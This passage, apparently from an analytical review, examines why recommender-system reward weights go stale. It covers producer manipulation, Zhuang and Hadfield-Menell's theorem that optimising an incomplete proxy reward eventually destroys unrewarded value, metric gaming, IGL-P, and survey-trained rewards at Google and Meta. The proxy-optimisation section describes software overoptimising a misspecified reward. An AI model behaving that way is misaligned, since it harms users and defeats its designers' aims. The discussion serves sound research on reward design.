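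Because the producers' efforts are equal, they cancel out. If the better item leads by 0.3 and each producer adds 0.2, the better item still leads by 0.3. The best weights for the user are therefore the same as if nobody manipulated anything, and it makes no difference to her how easily producers can fake a signal.

Both producers would be better off if neither put effort into manipulating the ranking. The weights that are best for them favour signals that closely reflect what users value and are hard to fake. Producers waste the most effort when prediction error is at some intermediate level. Manipulation is pointless when the error is very large, because luck decides the ranking, or very small, because the better item nearly always wins.

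Taken literally, this is evidence against the idea that producers make a reward stop working, because the user's best weights never change. But the result depends on both producers finding it equally easy to fake clicks. If the producer of the worse item finds it easier and adds 0.6 while the other adds 0.2, the worse item moves ahead by 0.1. The model also assumes that producers' effort doesn't change the value of the item. A political party that makes its posts harsher to get more comments, as a Polish party told Facebook it had done, is changing the content itself. If both producers do this, the better item may still rank first. The model would then show no harm even though the user is reading something worse than before, because it measures her benefit by the chance that she gets the better of the two items.

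### Too much of the rewarded thing

A reward can fail even if the users, the app and the producers all stay the same, because increasing the reward changes what users are short of. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this in a general model, with a recommender as an example. Overall value is the sum of four things the recommender's designer cares about: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The model represents limited attention and screen space by requiring the squares of the four amounts to add up to no more than 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designer rewards only revenue and engagement.

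The table uses an invented starting point, with plenty of diversity and well-being, as a chronological feed might have.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Best point | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Gains used up | 6.8 | 2.0 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Highest reward | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

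The reward rises at every stage, but overall value rises only at first. A company that checked the reward early on would correctly find that raising it made things better. If the company checked again near the end, it would find that raising the reward made things worse, even though nobody had changed the formula.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers any number of attributes that people value. They assume that more of each attribute is always better but uses up more of a limited resource, and that the reward depends on only some of the attributes. They prove that if software keeps raising this reward towards its highest possible value, overall value will eventually fall to or below any given level, however low. This is true whichever attributes the designer includes and whatever method the software uses.

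The theorem has two conditions. First, any sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Formally, for every level of value, the set of feasible states with at least that value must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Second, at least one attribute that the reward leaves out must be able to fall low enough to cause the damage. In the table, the damage stops at 14.1 because the reward cannot rise any further once diversity and well-being reach zero.

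The proof starts from the acceptable state with the highest reward. Lowering an omitted attribute a little further frees some of the resource, which the software can use to raise a rewarded attribute. This increases the reward, so the state with the highest possible reward must be unacceptable.

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to forbid the software to change the omitted attributes, so that every rise in a suitably defined reward is a real gain. In the example, this is safe but brings no improvement, because with diversity and well-being fixed at 6.8, revenue and engagement at 2 each are already the best combination available.

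The designer can instead revise the reward regularly, each time choosing the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. This guarantees improvement as long as the software wastes nothing and moves only a short way between revisions. The designer should then reward revenue and engagement until all four amounts reach 5, and has to stop there. If the software might waste resources, only switching it off immediately is safe in the worst case.

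Combining the two methods works best. The designer rewards only the attribute that currently adds the most and the one that adds the least, holds the rest fixed, then repeats this with a new pair. In the example, the software first moves revenue and well-being to 5 each, then engagement and diversity to 5 each, and reaches the maximum of 20. The proof that this always reaches the best outcome requires further assumptions, mainly that benefits diminish smoothly.

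Revising the reward this way requires knowing how much a small increase in well-being would currently be worth. The designer left well-being out because it was so hard to measure, so the remedy depends on the missing information. The theorem also gives no timescale. It describes where the software ends up if it fully optimizes the reward, and a company may be years from that point or may never reach it.

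Sigerson and colleagues report a more everyday example from a workshop participant, which they call metric gaming. A company finds in past experiments that people who are active after 7 days also tend to be active after 60. It then sends everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts much about day 60, because people are now opening the app in response to the notification.

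### A company with new aims

According to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, after Twitter published its weights in 2023, its engineers said they were left over from Jack Dorsey's time as chief executive and replaced them with a set adjusted under Elon Musk. The replacement came after the company changed owners, and nothing in the report suggests that the old weights had stopped meeting the goals they were set for.

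A company can't choose a reward's weights from data alone, because the choice depends on which aims it values most. In experiments at Pinterest, Zhou and colleagues tested one setting that raised saves by 2.26% but lowered the number of related pins people saw by 0.21%, and another that raised saves by 0.66% and related pins by 0.30%. If Pinterest cares most about saves, it should choose the first. If it decides next year that it wants people to explore more, it should switch to the second. Users may gain or lose from that switch, so a reward that is out of date for the company is not necessarily out of date for them.

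### Why retraining the models does not repair the weights

Companies often retrain their prediction models on recent data, but this corrects only the predictions, not the reward. When group B doubles in size, each item still gets comments at the same rate, so the predictions don't need correcting. When videos start to play automatically, retraining updates the predictions of how often they play, but it doesn't account for a play now being weaker evidence of value.

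Wang and colleagues argue that fixed stand-ins for retention can become stale, and that their own rewards avoid this because Pinterest derives them from users' recent behaviour. This is true of part of the reward. If users start saving more after opening a certain kind of pin, the model will learn it. But people chose which actions earn credit and how short a closeup must be to count as shallow, and those rules stay the same until someone changes them.

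A company could retrain the weights as well, but it would need a target from outside the formula, such as survey answers or return visits, and these are scarcer and slower to arrive than clicks and comments. Clicks and comments can't be the target because the weights are meant to reflect how much each of them is worth.

### The cost of upkeep

Technical debt is the future maintenance a team takes on by building something quickly. Sculley and colleagues argue that machine learning systems build up more of it than ordinary software because parts that look separate affect each other through data, a problem they summarize as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

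For example, a team that sends notifications may start using the feed's comment predictions to decide which posts to send alerts about, without the feed team knowing. When the feed team retrains its model and the predictions rise by 20%, the notification software sends more alerts. More people then comment on those posts, and their comments become training data for the feed. Sculley and colleagues call the notification software an undeclared consumer, and the loop through users' behaviour a hidden feedback loop. They say such loops are harder to notice when they develop gradually.

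Teams can protect themselves with a frozen copy of the predictions, but the copy goes out of date. They can also add a second model that corrects the first, and perhaps a third that corrects the second. After a while, any improvement to one part makes the whole system worse, because the other parts have adapted to its faults. Hand-tuned weights can end up in the same position. Sculley and colleagues write from experience and don't quantify the harm. They say teams have no strict measure of technical debt to track.

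Each revision of the weights also needs new experiments. Zhou and colleagues say that changing the weights often takes weeks to months from idea to launch. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, and most tests in the industry last two weeks or less. That is a short time to judge a reward, because on social media the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect grows along an exponential curve, a one-week test captures about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%. By the time the rest appears, engineers may well have retrained the models again.

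Pinterest has shortened the time it takes to test a change to a reward. Its first system for rewards based on later behaviour calculated them in advance and stored them in a large table. To change a definition, such as how long after a recommendation an action still counts, engineers had to recompute the table and update every set of training data that used it. Getting from an idea to an experiment took about three weeks. The new system stores each user's actions for the day in order, and calculates the reward only when a model loads the data for training. Wang and colleagues report that getting from an idea to an experiment now takes about two days, and that training costs at most 5% more.

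The experiments still ran for three to four weeks on the homefeed, because faster computing doesn't shorten the time it takes to see whether users come back. The time from an idea to a result has therefore fallen from six or seven weeks to about four, a much smaller saving than the first step suggests.

### How fast rewards decay

No published study appears to have left a set of tuned weights unchanged and measured how well it served users over the following years, so the "few years" given by Maghakian and colleagues is a guess. How quickly weights go out of date probably depends heavily on the cause. A retrained model can make them outdated overnight, while a change in the mix of users may take years to do so.

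The closest available measurement comes from work at Netflix on 200 A/B tests with 1,098 test groups, cited in *PROXIMA* (2026), a paper on judging the reliability of proxies. Predictions based on the first 14 days were consistent with the outcomes after 63 days in 95% of cases. Precision for launch decisions was 79%, so about one in five changes that looked worth launching at 14 days no longer did at 63 days.

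Most participants in the workshop also thought that effects seldom change sign between the short run and the long run. They suspected that published work exaggerates how often this happens, because reversals make better stories. Microsoft, for example, found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the other direction. This is decent evidence that a proxy that works in a test will usually still work two months later. It is much weaker evidence about reward decay, because these studies follow one change over some weeks and don't test whether a link between signals and satisfaction that held in one year still holds three years later.

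The participants made an exception for changes to signals of content quality. Facebook once removed several quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with impressions up by about 0.4%. After two years they were less active than other users. This is a rare multi-year result, but it has two possible explanations. Clickbait may have been slowly driving people away from the start, or conditions may have changed so that the missing terms mattered more.

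Long experiments are also atypical. Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies normally end a test early if its effect is very large, and keep tests running mainly for their most important changes. They say that proxies learned from old notification experiments can become outdated as the notifications change, but they give no figures. They also say that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce.

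Two other papers come close to testing for decay. Milli and colleagues re-estimated their Facebook weights for each month of 2017 and used each set to rank the next month's links. Their results are averages over the months, so they don't show whether January's weights would have done worse by December. Their method also uses a "love" reaction as the standard of value and rates the other reactions by how closely they go along with it, so it would not detect a change if "love" itself came to mean less.

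At Pinterest, Zhou and colleagues tried an alternative pair of fixed weights, with the weight on related pins raised from 9.1 to 11.83. Saves fell by 0.24% and successful sessions barely changed. If the existing weights had been badly out of date, the new ones might have improved these results. But this was only one alternative, and the researchers chose it to match the average weights of another system, not because they expected it to be the best.

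Frequent revisions are also weak evidence that a reward has stopped working. X changed its penalty for "not interested" four times between August and December 2026, but that doesn't prove the earlier values had stopped working. To measure decay, a company could keep a small random group of users on the old weights, retune the weights for everyone else, and compare the two groups' survey answers and return visits every few months. The models and the app would have to change in the same way for both groups. Companies do run long comparisons, but Sigerson and colleagues say that companies often keep adding new changes to one group, which makes it hard to attribute the result to any one change.

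### The case for leaving a reward alone

If nobody knows how fast rewards decay, constant revision may do more harm than good. One argument for a stable reward is that it lets a company compare its system over time. In the two-group example, raising the weight on a comment from 0.56 to 0.68 lifts item 1's score from 0.206 to 0.218, about 6%, even though users behave the same. A manager who saw only the score would think the product had improved. To avoid this, a company can judge progress by a separate measure, such as retention or a fixed set of survey questions, and keep that measure the same for years while it changes the weights.

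The workshop's participants preferred simple proxies to elaborate ones, because managers want to know why a number has moved and lose trust if nobody can explain it. That is a good reason to keep the formula short and to explain each change, but a short formula can still go out of date.

A stronger argument is that each revision is another chance to mistake luck for improvement. Suppose engineers test 20 new weights, none of which makes any real difference, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement. The chance that at least one of them does is 64%. A team that retunes every month on short tests could keep changing its weights without improving them. It would be safer to revise a reward when an independent measure shows that it is failing, and to repeat the test before launching the new one.

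A stable reward is probably easier to game than one that changes, despite the argument that it is harder, because producers have as long as they like to learn what it favours. In the model by Milli and colleagues, producers' effort depends on how much each signal counts and how hard it is to fake, so a company that wants less manipulation should move weight to signals that are hard to fake. Frequent changes do hurt honest producers, who may lose their audience without having done anything wrong. But as Narayanan wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies can detect gaming and adjust their algorithms to resist it, and a company can't do that if it has promised to leave its reward alone.

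## Learning how each user gives feedback

Changing weights, splitting users into groups and adjusting time thresholds all require people to decide what a signal means. IGL-P, a method from Maghakian and colleagues, infers this for each user instead. It is a personalised form of interaction-grounded learning, in which software tries to maximise a reward it never observes by working out which reactions go with it. Interaction-grounded learning was originally inspired by the brain-computer interface, according to *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop version of the same work.

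IGL-P needs no weights for clicks, likes or comments. In exchange, it relies on strong assumptions about how people react.

### A reward the software never sees

As in any contextual bandit, the software receives a context *x*, which describes the user, and picks an item *a*. It then observes her feedback *y*, such as a click, a comment or no response, but not her satisfaction *r*. In the main version of IGL-P, *r* is 1 if she is satisfied, 0 if she is indifferent or not paying attention, and −1 if she is dissatisfied.

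Learning *r* from *y* requires an assumption about how the two are related, because a pleased user and an annoyed one could leave the same comments.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) introduced the problem and assumed that feedback depends only on satisfaction. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) kept that assumption. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) let feedback depend on satisfaction and the item, while Maghakian and colleagues let it depend on satisfaction and the user. The table applies each assumption to Facebook's "haha" reaction.

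| Assumption | Formally, given *r* | What it implies about users | What "haha" can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 2021 | *y* is independent of *x* and *a* | Everyone reacts alike to everything | The same thing everywhere |
| Xie and colleagues, 2022 | *y* is independent of *x* | Reactions vary by item, but all users react alike to the same item | Praise under a joke and mockery under a news report, for everyone |
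| Maghakian and colleagues | *y* is independent of *a* | Users differ, but each one reacts alike to everything | Praise from one person and mockery from another, whatever the post |

None of these assumptions fits Facebook's internal research, because the meaning of "haha" varied by both country and subject. IGL-P's assumption at least allows comments to mean different things to groups A and B in the two-group example.

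### Working back from the reaction to the item

A recommender normally predicts how a user will react to an item. IGL-P also does the reverse, predicting which item a user saw given who she is and how she reacted. Maghakian and colleagues call this inverse kinematics, after the problem of working out a robot's movement from its final position. They assume that the item affects a user's feedback only through her satisfaction, so if her reaction helps to identify the item, it must reveal something about how satisfied she was.

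Let *P(a | x)* be the chance that the system shows item *a* to user *x*. Bayes' rule gives the chance that she saw *a*, once her feedback is known:

P(a | y, x) = P(a | x) · P(y | a, x) / P(y | x)

The next step splits *P(y | a, x)* by hidden state, into the sum over *r* of *P(y | r, a, x) · P(r | a, x)*. The independence assumption removes *a* from the first of these factors, leaving *P(y | r, x)*. Applying Bayes' rule again gives

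P(a | y, x) = Σᵣ P(r | y, x) · [P(r | a, x) · P(a | x) / P(r | x)]

The factor before the bracket is the chance that this user is in state *r* when she reacts this way. The bracket is the share of her experiences of state *r* that come from item *a*.

This formula can't show which state is which, because exchanging the labels "satisfied" and "indifferent" for one user leaves the result unchanged. Maghakian and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. If the system picked items at random, each user would be indifferent more than half the time. And each kind of feedback from a given user comes from only one state, so that *P(r | y, x)* is always 0 or 1. When the user is indifferent, it follows that

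P(a | y, x) = P(r=0 | a, x) · P(a | x) / P(r=0 | x) < 2 · P(a | x)

because the numerator is at most *P(a | x)* and the denominator is more than a half. If the probability of the item comes out at more than twice its starting value, the user cannot have been indifferent.

Suppose an app shows a user one of ten photos at random, so each has a starting probability of 10% and the threshold is 20%. She comments when satisfied, presses "skip" or "dislike" when annoyed, and otherwise does nothing. The table gives the probability that she saw each photo, based on made-up tastes.

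| Photo | Chance she is satisfied | Chance she is annoyed | Probability after a comment | Probability after a skip or dislike | Probability after no response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 60% | 0% | 67% | 0% | 5% |
| Lake | 20% | 0% | 22% | 0% | 9% |
| Bridge | 10% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 10% |
| Spider | 0% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 6% |
| Each of six others | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |

A comment on the garden or the lake passes the threshold, and so does a skip of the spider, but silence never does. A comment on the bridge doesn't pass, although she was satisfied, because most of her comments are on other photos. The rule can therefore miss satisfaction, but under these assumptions it never classifies indifference as a stronger feeling.

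Rarity alone is not enough for the rule to use a feedback signal, although AIhub describes the method as learning which signals are rare. If this user presses the wrong button on 1% of visits regardless of the photo, each photo still has a probability of 10% after a wrong press, so the rule ignores that press.

A working recommender doesn't pick items at random, and a good one mostly shows things people like. IGL-P reweights its records to correct for this, much as Spotify did in its offline estimates, so that all ten photos count equally. An ordinary contextual bandit then learns from the inferred rewards as if it had observed them.

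### Telling annoyance from pleasure

In the example, the rule flags both the garden and the spider but doesn't distinguish the one the user liked. With only two hidden states, satisfied and not satisfied, IGL-P treats every flagged reaction as satisfaction. Maghakian and colleagues noticed this problem in Microsoft's data, where the two-state version sometimes optimized for obviously negative feedback. People ignore most of what they see, so strong annoyance can be as rare as strong pleasure.

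The three-state version needs a "definitely negative" signal, which satisfied users never send and dissatisfied users send at least some of the time. The software then assigns a reward of

- 0 if the item's probability is no more than twice its starting value
- −1/α if the probability is higher and the user sent the negative signal
- 1 if the probability is higher and she did not.

Here *α* is the share of dissatisfied reactions that include the negative signal. Suppose our user presses "dislike" 20% of the time when a photo annoys her, and "skip" the other 80%. A dislike then earns −5 and a skip earns 1. Even though a skip earns a positive reward, the average reward for a photo that annoys her is 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so the spider photo ranks below the photos she ignores, and the software learns to avoid it.

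In a simulation with these proportions, the three-state version converged quickly and never optimised for dissatisfaction. The two-state version alternated between pleasing users and annoying them. It did well only when the simulation had no separate state for annoyance.

### Simulated users with opposite habits

In one experiment, Maghakian and colleagues tested whether the method could discover that the same reaction means opposite things when it comes from different users. They used Covertype, a dataset for predicting which type of forest covers a piece of land. The software received a description of the land and the identity of one of 100 simulated users, then guessed the forest type. The user answered with one of 100 words. Half the words meant that the guess was right and half that it was wrong, but the meanings were reversed for half the users.

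No shared set of weights could work here, because averaged over all users, each word is just as likely after a wrong guess as after a right one. IGL-P still sorted both the users and the words into two clearly separate groups without receiving the true answers. This is good evidence that the derivation works when its assumptions hold. But each simulated user followed one of only two conventions and never sent a word by accident.

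### Readers of five news outlets

A more realistic simulation used every post on the official Facebook pages of ABC News, CBS News, CNN, Fox News and The New York Times from May to November 2016. The software had to choose a post for a reader of one of the five outlets, based on the post's text and type. Maghakian and colleagues compared IGL-P with two contextual bandits meant to represent the two stages of Facebook's formula. One maximised emoji reactions other than likes, and the other maximised comments.

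The reward for comments worked well for CBS readers but raised dissatisfaction among readers of ABC, Fox and The New York Times. The reward for emoji ended up maximising dissatisfaction among CBS and CNN readers, who express displeasure through many of the emoji. IGL-P did well in all five groups.

The dataset contains only total counts of reactions for each post, and nobody asked the readers whether they were satisfied. Maghakian and colleagues therefore used those counts to estimate whether an outlet's readers had a positive, neutral or negative experience. They then generated each reader's feedback from fixed probabilities that depended on the outlet and on this estimate, but not on the post. IGL-P assumes the same independence, so the simulation was bound to favour it.

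The two rival rewards are also much cruder than Facebook's real formula, so AIhub goes too far in saying the result shows how unfairly earlier versions of that formula treated some readers. The experiment shows that a plausible difference in how groups react is enough to make one reward harm several of them. It cannot show that such differences cause the unequal accuracy that Neophytou and colleagues measured, although Maghakian and colleagues present it as a test of that idea.

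### Microsoft's image recommendations

The strongest evidence comes from a Microsoft product that recommends images to hundreds of millions of people. Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* identifies it as Windows Spotlight. Users can click on an image, like it, dislike it or do nothing. Microsoft already had a contextual bandit with a hand-tuned reward, which AIhub describes as the result of years of costly trial and error. That bandit earned more clicks and more likes than bandits that maximised only clicks or only likes.

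Maghakian and colleagues compared IGL-P with this system on millions of interactions over several days. In the table, 1 means the same amount of feedback as the baseline and 1.067 means 6.7% more. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets. The lower two rows come from different dates.

| System | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGL-P, three states | 1.067 (0.999 to 1.152) | 1.029 (0.985 to 1.054) | 1.072 (0.751 to 1.274) |
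| IGL-P, two states | 1.005 (0.926 to 1.091) | 0.949 (0.914 to 0.988) | 1.337 (1.141 to 1.557) |
| IGL-P, three states, other dates | 1.010 (1.000 to 1.020) | 1.026 (1.006 to 1.049) | 0.918 (0.890 to 0.955) |
| Bandit rewarded for clicks, other dates | 0.979 (0.968 to 0.990) | 0.959 (0.935 to 0.977) | 1.311 (1.234 to 1.348) |

The two-state version drew a third more dislikes than the hand-tuned system and fewer likes, so the third state matters in practice. For the three-state version, all three intervals in the top row include 1. The paper's caption calls this version "equivalent" to the hand-tuned baseline, but the paper's discussion and Microsoft Research both say it "outperforms" that baseline, and the workshop version says it "directionally improves". These figures alone don't fully support any of those descriptions, because they don't establish an improvement, and an interval from 25%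 fewer dislikes to 27% more is too wide to establish equivalence.

The figures from the other dates may explain the stronger claim. They compare each system with a baseline that was more likely the hand-tuned system than the bandit rewarded for clicks, although the paper names the bandit. The bandit has its own row, and a system compared with itself would score exactly 1 on everything. A conference poster by Maghakian and colleagues also labels the same IGL-P figures as comparisons with the hand-tuned system. If the poster is right, IGL-P had about 8% fewer dislikes and 2.6% more likes than the hand-tuned system, and neither interval includes 1. The group's conference slides also fit this reading, since they report a match on positive signals and an improvement on negative ones.

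IGL-P came impressively close to a carefully tuned system without any hand-set weights, even though the tuned system had learned from about ten times as much data, according to the workshop version. It is less clear whether any user saw IGL-P's choices. The paper's discussion calls the experiment "deployed", but according to its description of the method, the contexts came from logged production data. This suggests that the results were estimated from old records, not measured in an A/B test.

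The comparison also counts every click, like and dislike as if it meant the same from everyone, the practice IGL-P is supposed to replace. If IGL-P had learned that some people click when they are annoyed and stopped provoking those clicks, the missing clicks would count against it in the table. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation is an open problem when nobody can observe the true reward, and suggest checking against later outcomes such as subscription renewals. They also say they relied mostly on simulations because figures on customer segments were sensitive. The published results from Microsoft therefore give no breakdown by user group and cannot show whether IGL-P served any group better than the shared reward did.

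### Where the assumptions fail

The rule can give the opposite of the right answer for a user who is easy to please. Suppose she likes six of the ten photos and is indifferent to the other four. After a comment, each of the six has a probability of 1 in 6, or 17%, which is below the 20% threshold. After silence, each of the other four has a probability of 25%, so the software would treat her silence as satisfaction and show her the photos that bore her. This could easily happen in a large recommender, where the retrieval step has already removed most of the items a user wouldn't want. Maghakian and colleagues say that when the set of items changes from one round to the next, they reweight the set towards items with low rewards, but they don't give the details.

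The requirement that each reaction come from only one state does not hold in practice. The workshop version acknowledges that every kind of feedback is sometimes accidental, and leaves the theory for such cases to future work. Small errors can matter. If the user in the earlier table also comments on 3% of the photos that leave her indifferent, the probability of the lake photo after a comment falls from 22% to 19%. Her comments on it then no longer count, though nearly all of them are still sincere.

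The same reaction from one user can also mean different things on different content. Someone may use "haha" to show they enjoyed a joke and to mock a politician, but IGL-P has to give both the same meaning. Maghakian and colleagues cite research showing that feedback on Facebook depends on content. They say the problem is intractable if feedback can depend on the user and the item in any way, but might be manageable if the dependence is more limited.

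The "definitely negative" signal partly brings back the fixed rewards that IGL-P was meant to remove. In the news simulation, Maghakian and colleagues chose the "angry" reaction as this signal and treated it as negative for all five groups of readers.

A reader may be glad to have read about a corrupt official and still press "angry" half the time. With *α* at 0.2, the post's average reward is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. A post that really annoys her gets an average of only −0.2 if she presses "angry" one time in five, so the software would steer much more strongly away from the post she values than from the one she dislikes. The mathematics allows a different negative signal for each user, but somebody has to find out what each user's signal is.

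IGL-P still leaves engineers far less to choose by hand than a formula with 22 weights does. They choose which reactions to record, which one is definitely negative, and the value of *α*.

### What happens when users change

None of these experiments measured how rewards go out of date. The simulated users never changed their habits, the news readers reacted according to fixed probabilities, and the Microsoft data covered only days. The reversed meanings in the forest experiment were inspired by the way words change over time, as "terrific" once meant inspiring terror, but each simulated user followed a single convention. The claim in the slides by Maghakian and colleagues that IGL-P "can easily adapt and evolve" with changing systems and users is therefore a prediction.

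Learning the reward from feedback could partly prevent it from going out of date. If a video app starts playing every video automatically, a play no longer helps to identify which video the user saw. The model's probability for that video falls back towards its starting value, and IGL-P stops treating plays as a sign of satisfaction without anyone revising a weight. The model needs enough new data first, and old records could skew its predictions until then.

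The hand-set parts could still go out of date. With *α* at 0.2, suppose the share of annoying items on which users press "dislike" falls from 20% to 15%. The average reward for an annoying item becomes 0.15 × (−5) + 0.85 × 1 = +0.10. Annoying items now rank above items that people ignore, so the software starts to recommend them more. The average reward becomes positive once the "dislike" rate falls below one in six.

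Maghakian and colleagues varied how often simulated users pressed "dislike". At lower rates, IGL-P learned more slowly but eventually did well. However, each simulation kept one rate throughout, and they don't report the value of *α* in each. To test for decay, they could have changed some users' habits halfway through and measured how long IGL-P took to recover.

### A guarantee for two hidden states

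Maghakian and colleagues did not prove how fast IGL-P learns. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, gave the first guarantee for feedback that depends on the user. They measure regret, the total satisfaction lost compared with always choosing the best item for each user. Over *T* rounds, regret grows at most in proportion to *T*^(2/3), apart from factors for the number of items and the complexity of the models. The upper limit on the average loss per round therefore shrinks over time, falling about tenfold when the number of rounds grows a thousandfold.

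Zhang and colleagues also found that the twice-the-starting-value rule is fragile, because it jumps from no reward to full reward at a single point. The software only estimates these probabilities, so a small error near that point can switch the reward from none to full, or the reverse. They replace the jump with a gradual increase. Where it occurs depends on two numbers the designer must supply, a limit on the total satisfaction the items offer and a minimum for the satisfaction the best item offers.

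If nothing annoyed the user in the table, her ramp could start at 39% and reach full reward at 67%, the garden's true probability after a comment. An estimate of 60% would then earn a reward of 0.76, whereas a reward that jumped at 67% would give zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that with exact probabilities, the ramp never overstates a user's satisfaction and matches it for her best item, so maximising the inferred reward also maximises the real one.

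Zhang and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. The software guessed the digit and received a picture of the next digit if it was right or the previous one if it was wrong. After 60,000 rounds, the better of their two algorithms read 90.3% of new digits correctly with the ramp and 89.4% with the jump. For the other algorithm, the figures were 75.9% and 72.6%. They call the ramp's advantage a clear margin, but they ran each version only four times, and the results with the ramp varied between runs by more than the gain (standard deviations of 3.7 and 4.9 percentage points). The experiment shows convincingly that software can learn from unlabelled reactions, but it is weak evidence that the ramp helps.

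In another test, the software learned from written replies alone to choose the best of five answers to a question. A language model wrote both the replies and the good answers, so this test had no real users either.

The guarantee has a drawback for users, because both algorithms begin by recommending items at random. With ten items and a million rounds, one algorithm's formula requires more than 90,000 random recommendations. The guarantee also applies only to models with two hidden states. Microsoft's recommender data had already revealed a problem with a two-state model, and no comparable guarantee covers the three-state version that fixed it.

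### Decisions that take several steps

A conversation or a browsing session involves a series of choices, and the user may react only at the end. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to this case. The software first learns how to reach each possible final situation and ignores those it can hardly ever reach. In each remaining situation, it tries final actions at random and uses the user's feedback to infer which action it took, as IGL-P does with items.

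This fails if every final action is equally good or bad, since feedback then doesn't reveal which one the software took. This happens, for example, when a chatbot can only give useless answers. The software can detect these situations because all the probabilities stay at their starting values, but it can't measure how satisfied the user is, so the designer has to supply that number, such as a reward of zero for "I don't know".

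Regret now grows as *T*^(3/4), so reducing the average loss tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many interactions, rather than 1,000 times as many. In a small artificial problem with three steps, where 30% of the simulated users gave reversed feedback, the software reached an average reward of about 0.7, close to the best possible 0.729. On about 3,700 restaurant and cinema booking dialogues, each with a clarifying question and a booking, it reached 0.95 out of 1.

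The extension fits a booking better than a feed, because it assumes that the user is either satisfied or not and that this depends only on the last step. Someone scrolling through posts can be pleased by one and annoyed by the next. Zhang and colleagues leave feedback during an interaction to future work.

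## Checking the reward against surveys and later behaviour

IGL-P infers satisfaction from how people react. A company can also look for evidence of satisfaction by asking users what they thought of an item or seeing whether they come back. Facebook surveyed users in 2017 but then set its points by hand. Google, Meta and TikTok have since trained models to predict survey answers and used the predictions in their rankings, and Netflix has trained models to identify plays that tend to go with long-term use.

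### Google's predicted survey answers

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues) describes a survey in which Google asks users of a large recommendation platform to rate an item they recently consumed from 1 to 5. The response rate is only about 2%, and the platform records thousands of interactions for every answer. The answers are useful because behaviour is a poor substitute for them. In more than two million interactions with a survey answer, users who had completed the same share of an item gave quite different ratings.

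Google's system therefore predicts how each user would have answered the survey. One part of the system picks items, and another estimates the chance that the user would rate an item 4 or 5, which Google counts as satisfied. The second part has few survey answers to learn from, so it reuses what the first part has learned about users and items from users' behaviour. Because most answers are favourable, a model could learn to predict that everyone is satisfied. To prevent this, the engineers gave each unfavourable answer several times the weight of a favourable one, then rescaled the predictions to match the true proportion of favourable answers.

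The reward is engagement multiplied by the predicted chance of a 4 or 5, or zero if that chance is 0.75 or less. The table uses invented numbers to show why the cutoff matters.

| Item | Engagement | Chance of a 4 or 5 | Engagement × chance | Reward with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long quiz show | 10 | 70% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Short tutorial | 6 | 90% | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Multiplication alone still favours the quiz show. In live tests, the multiplication-only version reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. The version with the cutoff did considerably better.

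Over more than a month, the new reward raised five-star survey answers by 0.48% and cut one- and two-star answers by 1.89%. Dislikes fell by 1.11% and dismissals by 3.03%. The gains are small partly because this system only nominates items for a separate model to rank. Christakopoulou and colleagues most emphasise "satisfied engagement", which rose by 0.23%. That measure relies on a second model's predictions of survey answers, and the two models could make the same mistakes. The real answers are better evidence, and so are the dislikes, because the satisfaction model was not trained on them.

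### How well Meta's rules matched what Reels users said

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) offers a rare measurement of how well a company's rules matched what users say. Each day, Meta asks randomly chosen viewers to what extent a video they have just seen matches their interests. When Meta's older rules marked a video as a match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for a model trained on the survey answers. The rules found 45.4% of the real matches, while the model found 66.1%. The rules were right about 59.5% of all videos, and the model about 71.5%.

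Together, these figures imply that about 39% of the videos were real matches. The table converts them into counts per 1,000 videos.

| | Marked as a match | Correctly marked | Real matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older rules | 369 | 178 | 215 |
| Survey-trained model | 411 | 260 | 133 |

Labelling every video a mismatch would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's rules, though it would have found nothing to recommend. The new model is much better, but more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are still mismatches.

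The new model is a small layer on top of the main one. It takes the main model's predictions and details about the user and the video, and learns how they relate to the survey answers. In effect, it learns the weights that engineers otherwise choose by hand. In the two-group example, it could learn that users in group B tend to give worse survey answers about videos they are likely to comment on, as long as its inputs distinguish B's members and enough of them answer the survey. Meta adds the model's output to its scoring formula as another term, so people still decide how much weight it gets.

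In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention, but gives no figure for it and no results by user group. Its planned future work includes improving recommendations for people with little history and for different kinds of users.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

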